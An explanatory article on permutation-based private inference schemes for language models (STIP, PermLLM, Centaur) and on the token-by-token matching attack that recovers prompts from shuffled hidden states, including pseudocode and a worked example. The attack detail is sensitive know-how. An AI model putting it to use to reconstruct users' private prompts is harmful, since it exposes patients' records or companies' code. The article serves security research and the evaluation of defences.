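# Recovering prompts from permuted hidden states of language models

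## What are permuted hidden states, and who gets to see them?

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, using billions of learned numbers called weights. Large models need expensive hardware, so most people and companies send their text, called the prompt, to a server that someone else runs. The server's operator can read the prompt, which may contain a patient's record or a company's source code. Private inference refers to methods that let a server run a model on a prompt without revealing the prompt to the operator.

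One family of these methods hides the prompt by shuffling, or permuting, the numbers that the model computes from it. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups published such schemes, called STIP, PermLLM and Centaur, and argued that there were too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) then recovered prompts from shuffled numbers almost perfectly in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. Both the schemes and the attacks depend on how a model turns text into numbers.

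### From a prompt to a table of numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Many current models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. Take the prompt "My knee hurts" and suppose that each word is one token. The software first replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, say 5, 812 and 2,047. It then looks up those numbers in the embedding table, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and copies out the three rows. These are the tokens' starting vectors. In a toy model whose vectors have four entries, the result might look like this:

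| Token | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| knee | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| hurts | 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The model passes this table through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a table of the same shape with different numbers. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. If a hidden state has d entries, a prompt of N tokens gives an N-by-d table at every layer. Here N is 3 and d is 4. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, d is 4,096. After the last layer, a matrix called the model head converts the last row into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the next token from those scores, adds it to the prompt and repeats.

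Most of the computation inside a layer is linear, meaning it multiplies the table by matrices of weights and adds up the results. A few nonlinear steps come between the multiplications. Softmax turns raw scores into positive fractions that sum to one. An activation function such as GeLU transforms each number separately. Layer normalization rescales each row to a standard size.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes two vectors, a query and a key, and multiplies queries by keys to score how strongly one token should draw on another. The vast majority of recent language models are "decoder-only", as Pal, Choi and colleagues note in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*. Attention in these models is causal, meaning a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state for "My" therefore depends on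 "My" alone, at every layer. The state for "knee" depends on "My knee", and only the state for "hurts" depends on the whole prompt. If the user had typed "My knee itches", the first two rows would be the same.

### Why anyone would shuffle hidden states

Cryptography already offers ways to compute on data without reading it. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly calculate a result from inputs that none of them can read alone. A common building block is additive secret sharing. To share the number 7, the user gives one party a random number, such as 5,318, and gives the other 7 minus 5,318. Neither share reveals anything by itself, and the two add up to 7. In homomorphic encryption, the server calculates directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt.

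Both approaches are slow for language models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, reports that PUMA, the first multiparty system to run a model with seven billion weights, takes about five minutes per generated token. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, used homomorphic encryption alone and needed 366.4 seconds to run Llama 3 8B over a 128-token input on one Nvidia H100 chip. Larger models take longer. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 private inference systems and found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. They projected that a model with around 70 billion weights would need minutes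 to hours of computing per token.

The nonlinear steps account for much of this. Matrix multiplications take most of the running time in ordinary inference, but Das and colleagues explain that the nonlinear steps take most of it under cryptography. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) cites measurements for BERT-base, an older and much smaller model, in which softmax took 67.8% of the running time under multiparty computation and GeLU another 18.6%. Cryptographic tools handle addition and multiplication well, but designers have to replace exponentials, divisions and square roots with long polynomials or many rounds of messages between the parties. Fan and colleagues add that hidden states generally contain a few entries far larger than the rest, which widen the range that a polynomial has to cover accurately.

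Shuffling can avoid this bottleneck. If a party can do the nonlinear steps on unencrypted numbers whose order is secret, those steps take little more time than they would with no protection.

### Why the model still gives the right answer

A shuffle would be useless if it spoiled the calculation. It does not, provided that the weights move along with the data. Write the shuffle as a permutation matrix π, a d-by-d matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the table X by π on the right reorders its columns. The transpose πᵀ reverses the reordering, so ππᵀ is the identity matrix. For any weight matrix W, it follows that

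(Xπ)(πᵀW) = X(ππᵀ)W = XW.

For example, the row for "My" is (2, −1, 0, 3). If one column of W is (1, 4, 5, 2), their product is 2 − 4 + 0 + 6 = 4. If we move the fourth entry to the front and the second to the back in both lists, the row becomes (3, 2, 0, −1), the column becomes (2, 1, 5, 4), and the product is 6 + 2 + 0 − 4, which is again 4. A server that holds only the two reordered lists therefore gets the correct result.

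Nonlinear steps are even more forgiving. GeLU treats every number separately, so it makes no difference where in the row a number stands. Layer normalization depends on the average and spread of a row, and softmax on a sum over the row, none of which change with the order. (Layer normalization has a few weights of its own, which must move too.)

This property is called permutation equivariance, meaning that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proves it for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Reordering the table's columns requires matching changes to the weights, while reordering its rows requires none in an encoder, which is a transformer without the causal rule.

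Rows are harder to shuffle in causal models, because causal attention depends on the tokens' order. Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, considered sending the server a causal mask (the matrix that specifies which tokens each token may draw on) in the same shuffled order as the rows. They rejected the idea because the server knows what an unshuffled mask looks like. With three tokens, one row of the mask permits one token, another two and another all three, so anyone who sees the mask can recover the order by counting the permitted tokens in each row.

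### The kinds of shuffle

Four shuffles of the N-by-d table matter for the schemes and the attacks on them.

A hidden-dimension permutation reorders the d numbers within each hidden state. A scheme can apply the same shuffle to every row or draw a separate one for each row, and papers do not always distinguish the two. A token-order permutation reorders the N rows but leaves each hidden state intact, so an observer cannot tell which token came first. A combined permutation applies a separate shuffle within each row, then shuffles the rows. An unrestricted permutation shuffles all Nd numbers in the table together, so any number can end up anywhere.

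The number of possible outcomes is a matter of factorials, where d! stands for d × (d − 1) × … × 1.

| Shuffle | Possible outcomes | "My knee hurts", four entries per token |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-dimension, one shuffle for all rows | d! | 24 |
| Hidden-dimension, separate shuffle for each row | (d!)^N | 13,824 |
| Token-order | N! | 6 |
| Combined | N! × (d!)^N | 82,944 |
| Unrestricted | (Nd)! | 479,001,600 |

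At a realistic size such as d = 4,096, even a single shuffle shared by all rows has more than 2^43,250 possible outcomes. Permuting the token order of a short prompt gives far fewer, because the number of orderings depends only on the prompt's length.

The shuffle a scheme can use depends on the step. GeLU works under an unrestricted permutation. Softmax and layer normalization need all the numbers of a row together, so the least restricted permutation they allow is the combined one.

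A vocabulary permutation is a secret renumbering of the tokens, which differs from a permutation of hidden states despite the similar name. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one in AloePri, a ByteDance scheme described in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*. Before sending any prompt, the client draws a random renumbering, reorders the rows of the embedding table and the matching columns of the model head to fit, and uploads the altered model. If "knee" was token 812 and the renumbering makes it 60,431, the client sends 60,431, and the server finds the vector for "knee" in that row of the altered table. The reply also uses the new numbers, and the client translates it back. A vocabulary of V tokens has V! possible renumberings.

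Renumbering alone does not change a vector's entries. The row for "knee" is still (1, 5, −2, 0), but in a different place. A server with a copy of the original table could look for the same row in both tables, so Lin and colleagues also add noise to the table and multiply the weights by secret matrices.

### What the parties may and may not do

Who gets to see a hidden state depends on who takes part and how they are assumed to behave. STIP, PermLLM and Centaur all assume semi-honest parties. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. It may store them and analyze them for weeks with whatever computing power it has. A malicious party may also send false messages or skip steps, and Das and colleagues observe that protecting against this adds substantial overhead.

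The semi-honest assumption rules out some fairly obvious tricks. In STIP, for example, a cloud company could break the assumption by signing up as an ordinary customer and receiving the same secret shuffle as other customers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this would expose those customers' data, and suggest running several copies of the model with different shuffles to limit the damage.

Schemes with more than two parties usually must also assume that certain parties do not collude. Often one party holds the shuffled data and another knows the shuffle, so the protection lasts only as long as they do not share this information with each other.

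### STIP: the server works on shuffled data throughout

STIP, the Secure Transformer Inference Protocol, has three parties: a developer that owns the model, a server that runs it and a user with a prompt. Yuan and colleagues separated the developer from the server because they had needed to rent computing power from someone else for both a campus security chatbot and a car cabin assistant they had built.

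The developer draws random shuffles: π for the hidden states, another for the output scores, and three more for the inner workings of each layer. It reorders all the layers' weights to match and sends them to the server. The user receives the embedding table, π and the output shuffle. To process "My knee hurts", the user's device looks up the three starting vectors, applies π to each and sends the result, Xπ. The server runs the reordered model like any other and returns the scores in a shuffled order, which the user can reverse. For each further token, the user appends the previous one and sends the embeddings again.

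The developer knows π but never receives the user's data. The server does not know π, but it has the user's data as shuffled embeddings, along with the reordered weights and every intermediate result up to the final scores. Each layer adds its input to its output, so the two must be in the same order. The same π therefore shuffles all the hidden states passed between layers. This is a hidden-dimension permutation with one shuffle for all rows.

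The true attention scores for the prompt are the one intermediate result that the server computes unshuffled. The queries and keys in a layer are shuffled in the same way, so the shuffles cancel when the server multiplies one by the other, just as π and πᵀ cancel in the identity above.

### PermLLM: the user works on shuffled data at the nonlinear steps

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses shuffling more sparingly. Its two main parties are the model's provider and the user, and a helper prepares random numbers for them in advance. The linear steps use secret sharing, so neither main party can read the hidden states during these steps. At each nonlinear step, the provider and user run a short protocol that gives the user the actual values in shuffled order. The user applies the function, and a second run of the protocol restores the original order and turns the results back into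 secret shares.

According to the scheme's algorithms, the provider holds the shuffle, although one sentence of the description says that the user draws it, which would defeat the purpose. The helper also learns the shuffle. The user sees hidden states under a combined permutation at layer normalization, and the inputs to the activation function under an unrestricted one. At softmax, the user sees a table with one row for each attention head (a parallel copy of the attention mechanism) and one column for each token, also under a combined permutation. The user then receives the scores for the next token in shuffled order, picks a token and finds its real number through an encrypted lookup.

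In Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks, PermLLM applied GeLU to 100,000 values with three rounds of communication and 1.15 megabits of traffic, while PUMA needed about 200 rounds and 170 megabits. The full PermLLM system ran ChatGLM-6B, a model with six billion weights, at around three seconds per token over a fast connection.

The values are hidden even from the user who wrote the prompt, because a user who collected enough unshuffled results could start to work out the provider's weights. In this arrangement, secret sharing keeps the prompt from the provider and the shuffle protects the model, although Thomas and colleagues count any party that receives the shuffled values as a potential attacker on the prompt.

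### Centaur: the cloud works on shuffled data at the nonlinear steps

In STIP, the user receives the embedding table, which the developer may want to keep private, and the server sees the true attention scores. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *CENTAUR* to fix both weaknesses by keeping STIP's three parties and adding secret sharing.

In Centaur, the user splits the input into two shares and sends one to the developer and one to the cloud company. Both work with reordered weights. Most linear steps require no communication, because each party multiplies its share by weights it already holds. Multiplying queries by keys does require communication, because both exist only as shares, but it no longer exposes the scores. Before a nonlinear step, the parties make sure their shares are in shuffled order. The developer then sends its share to the cloud, which adds the two shares, applies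 softmax, GeLU or layer normalization to the shuffled values, splits the result into new shares and returns one to the developer.

The cloud thus sees shuffled hidden states several times in every layer, again with one shuffle for all rows. It also holds the embedding table with its columns in the same secret order. The developer sees only shares. Centaur's published algorithms send the shuffled states to the cloud, although Thomas and colleagues describe the developer as the party that receives them. Luo and colleagues report that Centaur matches the accuracy of unprotected inference and runs at 5.0 to 30.4 times the speed of earlier multiparty systems.

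### The case for believing the shuffles are safe

None of the three groups could prove that the shuffled values are secure by the standard cryptographers expect. Zheng and colleagues list their "non-standard security assumption" as a limitation, and Luo and colleagues concede that random permutation cannot directly provide theoretical security. They rely instead, as STIP does, largely on the number of possible orders. With 1,280 entries per hidden state, as in the largest model Luo and colleagues attacked in their own tests, the chance of guessing the order is about 1 in 2^11,372.

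That figure measures how hard it is to find the shuffle, but an attacker may not need to find it. A shuffle reorders numbers without changing any of them. Yuan and colleagues noticed this but thought it harmless in STIP, where the shuffle applies to intermediate values and not to the words themselves. Zheng and colleagues also noticed it, and described an attack that runs every possible prompt through the model and compares each resulting set of numbers with the observed set. They wrote that this would work if different prompts gave distinguishable sets, but only for an adversary with exponential computing power.

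## Why can a shuffled hidden state still identify a token?

Sorting the values in a hidden state from smallest to largest gives the same list whether or not they were shuffled first. An attacker can therefore check a guessed token against a shuffled hidden state without knowing the shuffle.

Suppose a toy model produces the hidden state (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1) if the next word of a prompt is "cat" and (0.3, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1) if it is "dog". The server sees (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5). Comparing the vectors entry by entry gives the wrong answer, because the absolute differences add up to 2.6 for "cat" and only 2.2 for "dog". Sorting all three vectors first gives the right one:

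| Vector | Sorted entries | Distance from the observed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | −0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | |
| "cat" | −0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0 |
| "dog" | −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

The last column is the sorted distance, which Thomas and colleagues use to compare shuffled hidden states. It equals the smallest total difference that any reordering of the two vectors can produce. Sorting therefore finds this minimum without trying all 24 orders in this example, or every order of a vector with 4,096 entries. Using a different shuffle for each row does not prevent this comparison, because every shuffle of a vector sorts to the same list.

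### Testing tokens instead of shuffles

An attacker who checks guesses this way searches through possible prompts instead of possible orderings. Trying whole prompts, as in the attack Zheng and colleagues described, is still hopeless, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^255 prompts of 50 tokens.

Causal attention makes the problem much easier, because the attacker can work through the rows in order. The first row has only one unknown token, which takes at most 128,000 tests to identify. Once that token is known, the second row also has only one unknown, and the same holds for each later row. The whole prompt therefore takes at most 50 × 128,000 tests.

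| What the attacker searches | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Orders of one hidden state with 4,096 entries | about 10^13,020 |
| Whole prompts of 50 tokens | about 10^255 |
| One token at a time, for 50 tokens | 6.4 million |

This shortcut works only if each token's numbers stay together in one row. Thomas and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack on an unrestricted permutation, which mixes the numbers of different tokens.

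Luo and colleagues tested Centaur against attacks that try to work out the shuffle, and found that doing so was very hard. In one test, a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly alters and recombines its best guesses) was even given a measure of how closely its output matched the true text. It still scored only 28.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the right order. These tests support only the claim that the shuffle is hard to find.

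Luo and colleagues also argued that context protects the user. An attacker who has seen the hidden state for "cat" in one prompt may not recognize "cat" after different words in another. This hinders an attacker who relies on a fixed list of hidden states, but it does not stop one who can run the model. That attacker computes each candidate's hidden state after the words already recovered, so the context matches the original.

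### Do different prompts give different hidden states?

Testing tokens works only if the wrong ones fail. Thomas and colleagues call this condition non-collision, which means that different token sequences must give distinguishable hidden states. If two tokens passed at every step, a 50-token prompt would have 2^50 (about a million billion) possible readings.

It is not obvious that language models meet this condition, because some of their parts discard information. Layer normalization, for example, gives practically the same output for a vector and for its double. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealized decoder-only model is almost always injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. With probability one, no two different prompts up to any fixed length give the same final hidden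 state for their last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The usual operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a curve on paper has no area. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to show that almost all choices do. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end.

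There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide still has measure zero. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of being in that set. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not move the weights into it. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

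The theorem concerns unsorted hidden states, but the reasoning seems to extend to sorted ones. Two vectors have the same sorted entries only if some shuffle turns one into the other. For each shuffle, this condition is a real-analytic equation in the weights, which holds only on a set of measure zero as long as some choice of weights violates it. There are finitely many shuffles, so the union of these sets also has measure zero.

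### Are the hidden states far enough apart?

Injectivity guarantees only that the distance between two hidden states is not zero. A distance of 10^−30 would satisfy the theorem but be useless to an attacker, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Graphics chips can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the attacker's hidden state for the correct token may differ slightly from the one the server observed.

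The attacker therefore needs the gap between candidates to be large compared with this noise. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) proves that hidden states can still be told apart after any disturbance smaller than half the distance between the two closest. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar result for recovering prompts one token at a time. In the toy example, "cat" and "dog" are 0.4 apart after sorting. If rounding changes the entries for "cat" by less than 0.2 in total, "cat" remains the closer match.

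A small error can swap two nearly equal entries in the sorted order, and Thomas and colleagues list robustness to such swaps as an extra requirement for their attack. These swaps do no harm for the correct token, because the sorted distance is the smallest difference over all reorderings and so can never exceed the total noise. Sorting can still cause misidentification, because it also brings wrong tokens closer. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) are far apart before sorting and identical afterwards.

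Measurements suggest that the gaps in real models are large enough, at least before sorting. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token hidden states of about five billion pairs. They found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than 10^−6 apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end.

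In a second test, which was closer to the attacker's problem, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the results. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Longer prompts do not appear to remove the gaps between hidden states. Von Strauss tested prompts of 16 to 512 tokens and found that the smallest gaps stayed fairly stable relative to the size of the hidden states.

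Very coarse rounding can cause collisions. Von Strauss computed hidden states normally, then rounded every entry to one of a limited number of levels. With 8 bits, or about 256 levels, all the tested prompts remained distinct. With 4 bits, or about 16 levels, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The levels had to cover values as large as the largest entry in the layer, so a few very large entries could make the steps between levels too coarse for the others.

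Rounding the model's weights is less damaging, because the model can still compute its hidden states at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. They also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers prompts from unshuffled hidden states. SIPIT recovered every token of 50 prompts of 10 tokens from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and of 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the much older GPT-2 Small. It needs the hidden state of every token. The theorem implies that the last token's hidden state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state to future work.

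Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, give another indication of how well separated the candidates are. They attacked unshuffled last-layer hidden states from GPT-2 Small, using ten-token prompts. For each token, their method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model nearly reproduces the observed hidden state, then tests the real tokens closest to that embedding. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it tested up to 2,000 tokens, and 97.5% when they raised the limit to 10,000 and doubled the number of adjustment steps. SIPIT's published code recovered all 100 prompts they tried it on.

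The failures therefore came from the search, not from collisions. Słowikowski and Majewski also summed the squared error between the observed hidden states and those of the recovered tokens. By the end of a prompt, the total was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones, partly because one wrong token changes every later hidden state. Even so, an attacker could tell from the error alone that a recovery had gone wrong, and at which token.

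None of these measurements involves sorting. The main evidence that real hidden states remain distinguishable after sorting is that Thomas and colleagues' attack used the sorted distance to recover shuffled prompts from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly. It could not have done so if many tokens had shared nearly the same sorted list.

### The argument from distance correlation

STIP and Centaur also argue for security in a way that does not depend on counting orders. They use distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Estimating it involves taking many samples of both quantities and checking whether samples that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. The result lies between 0 and 1, and its true value is 0 only if the quantities are independent.

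Both groups quote an inequality from a 2022 paper by Fei Zheng and colleagues on secret sharing and random permutation. Let x be a vector with d entries, A a random d-by-d matrix, π a random shuffle and b a random column of d weights. Writing dCor for distance correlation and E for the average over the random choices, the inequality is

E[dCor(x, xAπ)] ≤ E[dCor(x, xb)].

The left side describes a vector that has passed through a random linear layer and a shuffle. On the right, xb is a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of x. So on average, the shuffled vector is no more correlated with the original than xb is. Luo and colleagues add that reducing data to one dimension has already protected privacy in practice, and they conclude that shuffled hidden states leak even less.

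Thomas and colleagues object that a single number may not be safe either. An attacker only has to use it to choose among known candidates, not to reconstruct all 4,096 entries. For example, with the weights (1, −2, 0.5, 3), the vector for "cat" gives 1.95 and the one for "dog" gives 1.75, so an attacker can still easily tell them apart.

They support this objection with a theorem about two vectors x and y. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the two weighted sums differ by at least kD with a probability no lower than

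P(|γ| ≥ k√d),

where γ is a standard normal random number. The difference between the sums is itself normally distributed, and its standard deviation is the ordinary Euclidean distance between x and y, which is at least D/√d. For d = 4,096, √d is 64. The theorem thus guarantees a gap of D/64 with a probability of about 32%, and a gap of D/32 with a probability of about 5%.

This guarantee covers only one pair of vectors, but an attacker has to distinguish the correct token from 127,999 others. We can extend the bound by adding up the chances of failure for all the wrong tokens. To guarantee even odds that every one of them is at least kD away, k has to be about one thirteen-millionth. Rounding noise in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only two or three significant digits, could easily hide such a gap. The real gaps may be much larger than the guaranteed ones, so this calculation does not show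 that an attack would fail. Thomas and colleagues call success "plausible" and leave testing an attack to future work.

Their other two objections do not depend on whether a single number is safe. One is that distance correlation does not measure how easily someone can recover the original. Imagine a public table that randomly assigns each number from 1 to 1,000 a different number from the same range. The two columns have very little distance correlation, but anyone with the table can look up the original. Conversely, the readings of a thermometer that may be off by five degrees correlate strongly with the temperature but do not reveal it to the nearest degree. Thomas and colleagues prove that such reversals exist for any required level of precision. A model whose weights the attacker knows resembles the public table, because the attacker can compute what each candidate would produce.

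The inequality is also an average over random weights and shuffles, so it makes no promise about a particular trained model.

The remaining objection is that the inequality describes one vector passing through one linear layer, while a transformer processes a whole prompt and mixes information between tokens. Thomas and colleagues argue that a valid guarantee would have to cover the full N-by-d table. The inequality treats each vector separately, so it leaves out causal attention, which lets an attacker test one token at a time.

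## How does an attacker rebuild a prompt by testing one token at a time?

In the matching attack, the attacker guesses a token, runs the model on it and compares the result with the observed hidden states. The attacker keeps the token that fits, then repeats the process for the next one. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, call the attack conceptually simple, but say that to their knowledge nobody had described it before or shown that it works. The attack is easiest to follow when the hidden states are in their original order, and each kind of shuffle requires only a small change to the process.

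### The basic loop

Suppose the attacker has a copy of the model and the unshuffled hidden states for "My knee hurts" at layer l. The first row depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the first l layers as a one-token prompt. The attacker then compares the resulting vectors with the first row and finds that only "My" matches.

Next, the attacker runs every two-token prompt that begins with "My", such as "My dog", "My the" and "My knee". Each run produces two hidden states. The first is always the state for "My", so the attacker only needs to check the second. "My knee" is the prompt that reproduces the second row. The attacker then tests prompts that begin with "My knee" and finds "hurts" the same way.

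At step n, the attacker already knows the first n − 1 tokens. For each token v in the vocabulary, the attacker appends v to the known tokens, runs the model on the result up to layer l, and compares the last row of the output with row n of the observed table. The attacker doesn't need to run the layers after l, so attacking hidden states from an early layer takes less computing than attacking those from a late one.

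For a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, testing one token at a time takes at most V × N tests, while the whole-prompt search that Zheng and colleagues considered takes up to V^N. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the maximum number of tests for the token-by-token search but squares it for the whole-prompt search.

### What the loop depends on

Causal attention lets the attacker test one token at a time. In a model with two-way attention, such as BERT, the hidden state for "My" also depends on "knee" and "hurts". If the attacker ran "My" by itself, the result would differ from the observed row, and the correct token would fail the test. The attacker would have to guess the whole prompt to reproduce even one row, which would again require searching V^N possible prompts.

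Prompts to two-way models may still be unsafe, because someone might find a different search, perhaps one that starts with a rough guess at the whole text and improves it one token at a time. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that the proof of injectivity does not cover these models, and leave them as an open question.

The loop also needs a hidden state for every token. If the row for "knee" were missing, the attacker could not confirm "knee" before moving on and would have to test pairs of tokens against the row for "hurts". This would take up to V² tests, and each additional consecutive missing row would multiply that number by V. *Cascade*, a defense proposed by Ritual, the company where the attack originated, builds on the fact that matching relies on the full table.

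Each step depends on the earlier tokens being right. If the attacker accepts "Your" instead of "My", the model processes every later candidate after the wrong word, and even the correct tokens will generally not match. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm never goes back to correct a mistake. An attacker could add a way to do this fairly easily, because the distances jump after a wrong token, as Słowikowski and Majewski saw in their own attack. The attacker would return to the position where the jump began and try the next-best candidate.

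The attack also requires different prompts to give distinguishable hidden states, as discussed in the previous section. The attacker must also be able to run the model, which usually means having its weights.

### Why the attacker needs a threshold

Because of rounding noise, the attacker cannot count on a perfect match even for the correct token. The attacker may also be using different hardware from that which produced the hidden states. Thomas and colleagues list random seeds, environment variables and the initial contents of memory as other sources of variation, and note that the attacker may not know any of them.

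The attacker therefore measures distance instead of requiring an exact match. For each candidate token, the attacker adds up the absolute differences between the candidate's hidden state and the observed one, and accepts the token if the total is below a threshold, ε. If no token in the vocabulary has a total below ε, the attacker takes the closest one.

Suppose rounding moves the correct token's hidden state by at most 5, and the nearest wrong token's hidden state is 60 away from the correct one before rounding. Every wrong token is then at least 55 from the observed state, so any threshold between 5 and 55 separates the correct token from the wrong ones.

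Pal and colleagues warn that a threshold can be too high, which lets in wrong tokens, or too low, which may exclude every token. Setting it too high is more serious, because the attacker can accept a wrong token and lose the rest of the prompt. If it is too low, the attacker searches the entire vocabulary, but the closest token is still normally the correct one, so the mistake mainly wastes time.

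Thomas and colleagues used 50 prompts from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, to tune a separate threshold for each model, layer and type of shuffle. They found each threshold with a ternary search, which tries two values that divide a range into thirds, discards the outer third next to the worse value, and repeats on what is left. An attacker can do the same before seeing anyone's data, by running public text through the model.

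The table gives some of the thresholds they found.

| Layer | Gemma 2 2B, no shuffle | Gemma 2 2B, combined permutation | Llama 3.1 8B, no shuffle | Llama 3.1 8B, combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 21 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 204 | 47 | 18.3 | 9 |
| 21 | 400 | 118 | 76 | 14 |
| 26 | 318 | 51 | 156 | 14 |

These figures are totals over thousands of entries. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per hidden state, so a threshold of 14 allows an average difference of only about 0.003 per entry.

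The thresholds mostly rise with depth. Thomas and colleagues suggest this may be because noise spreads as it passes through the layers, but they did not test this. The thresholds are also lower under the combined permutation, where the attacker has to use the sorted distance. This is expected, since sorting shrinks both the rounding noise and the gaps between tokens.

### Adapting the loop to each shuffle

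Under a token-order permutation, the attacker does not know which row belongs to the first token, but only one row is the state of a token with nothing before it. The attacker runs each one-token prompt as before and compares the result with all N rows. If "My" matches the row at the bottom of the table, "My" is the first token. The attacker sets that row aside and compares the two-token prompts with the remaining rows.

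The attacker thus recovers the tokens in their original order, even though the rows were shuffled. Causal attention makes each row depend on exactly the tokens that came before it, so each row in effect encodes its position.

The extra comparisons take little time. A model with eight billion weights and 32 layers needs roughly 200 million multiplications to run one token through a single layer, while comparing the result with 50 rows of 4,096 entries takes about 200,000 subtractions. False matches are a larger problem, because each candidate now has up to N chances to match a row by accident. The attacker must therefore be able to distinguish hidden states at different positions as well as at the same position.

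A hidden-dimension permutation shuffles the entries within each row but leaves the rows in order. The attacker keeps the basic loop and replaces the ordinary distance with the sorted distance.

A combined permutation requires both changes. The attacker compares the sorted state of each candidate with the sorted version of every remaining row. This puts the strongest demand on the model, since hidden states must stay distinguishable across all positions even after sorting. A condensed version of the algorithm looks like this:

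```
remaining = the N observed rows, each sorted by value
prompt = empty

repeat N times:
    best_distance = infinity
    for each token, likeliest first:
        state = last row of model(prompt + token) at layer l
        sort state by value
        for each row in remaining:
            distance = sum of |state - row| over all entries
            if distance < best_distance:
                best_distance = distance
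                best_token = token
                best_row = row
        if best_distance < threshold:
            stop testing tokens
    append best_token to prompt
    delete best_row from remaining
```

The algorithm as Thomas and colleagues printed it differs in that, after finding a match, it stops comparing rows but keeps testing tokens. A later token that also came under the threshold could therefore overwrite the correct one. This looks like a slip, because their algorithm for unshuffled states stops at the first match.

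To see the loop at work, take "My knee hurts" again, with four entries per hidden state and a vocabulary of four tokens: "the", "My", "knee" and "hurts". The attacker sees these three rows, which we can label A, B and C:

| Row | Observed entries | Sorted entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −1.5, −0.2, 0.9 | −1.5, −0.2, 0.6, 0.9 |
| B | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, −1.2 | −1.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 |
| C | −0.7, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 1.1 |

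Let the threshold be 0.05. The attacker runs the candidates through the model, sorts their hidden states and gets the following distances:

| Text tested | Sorted state of its last token | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.9, 0, 0.4, 1 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| knee | −0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| My | −1.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.81 | 0.79 | **0.01** | 1.09 |
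| My hurts | −1.4, 0, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.60 | removed | 1.50 |
| My knee | −0.7, 0.3, 0.41, 1.1 | 1.69 | removed | **0.01** |
| My knee the | −1, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.00 | removed | removed |
| My knee hurts | −1.5, −0.21, 0.6, 0.9 | **0.01** | removed | removed |

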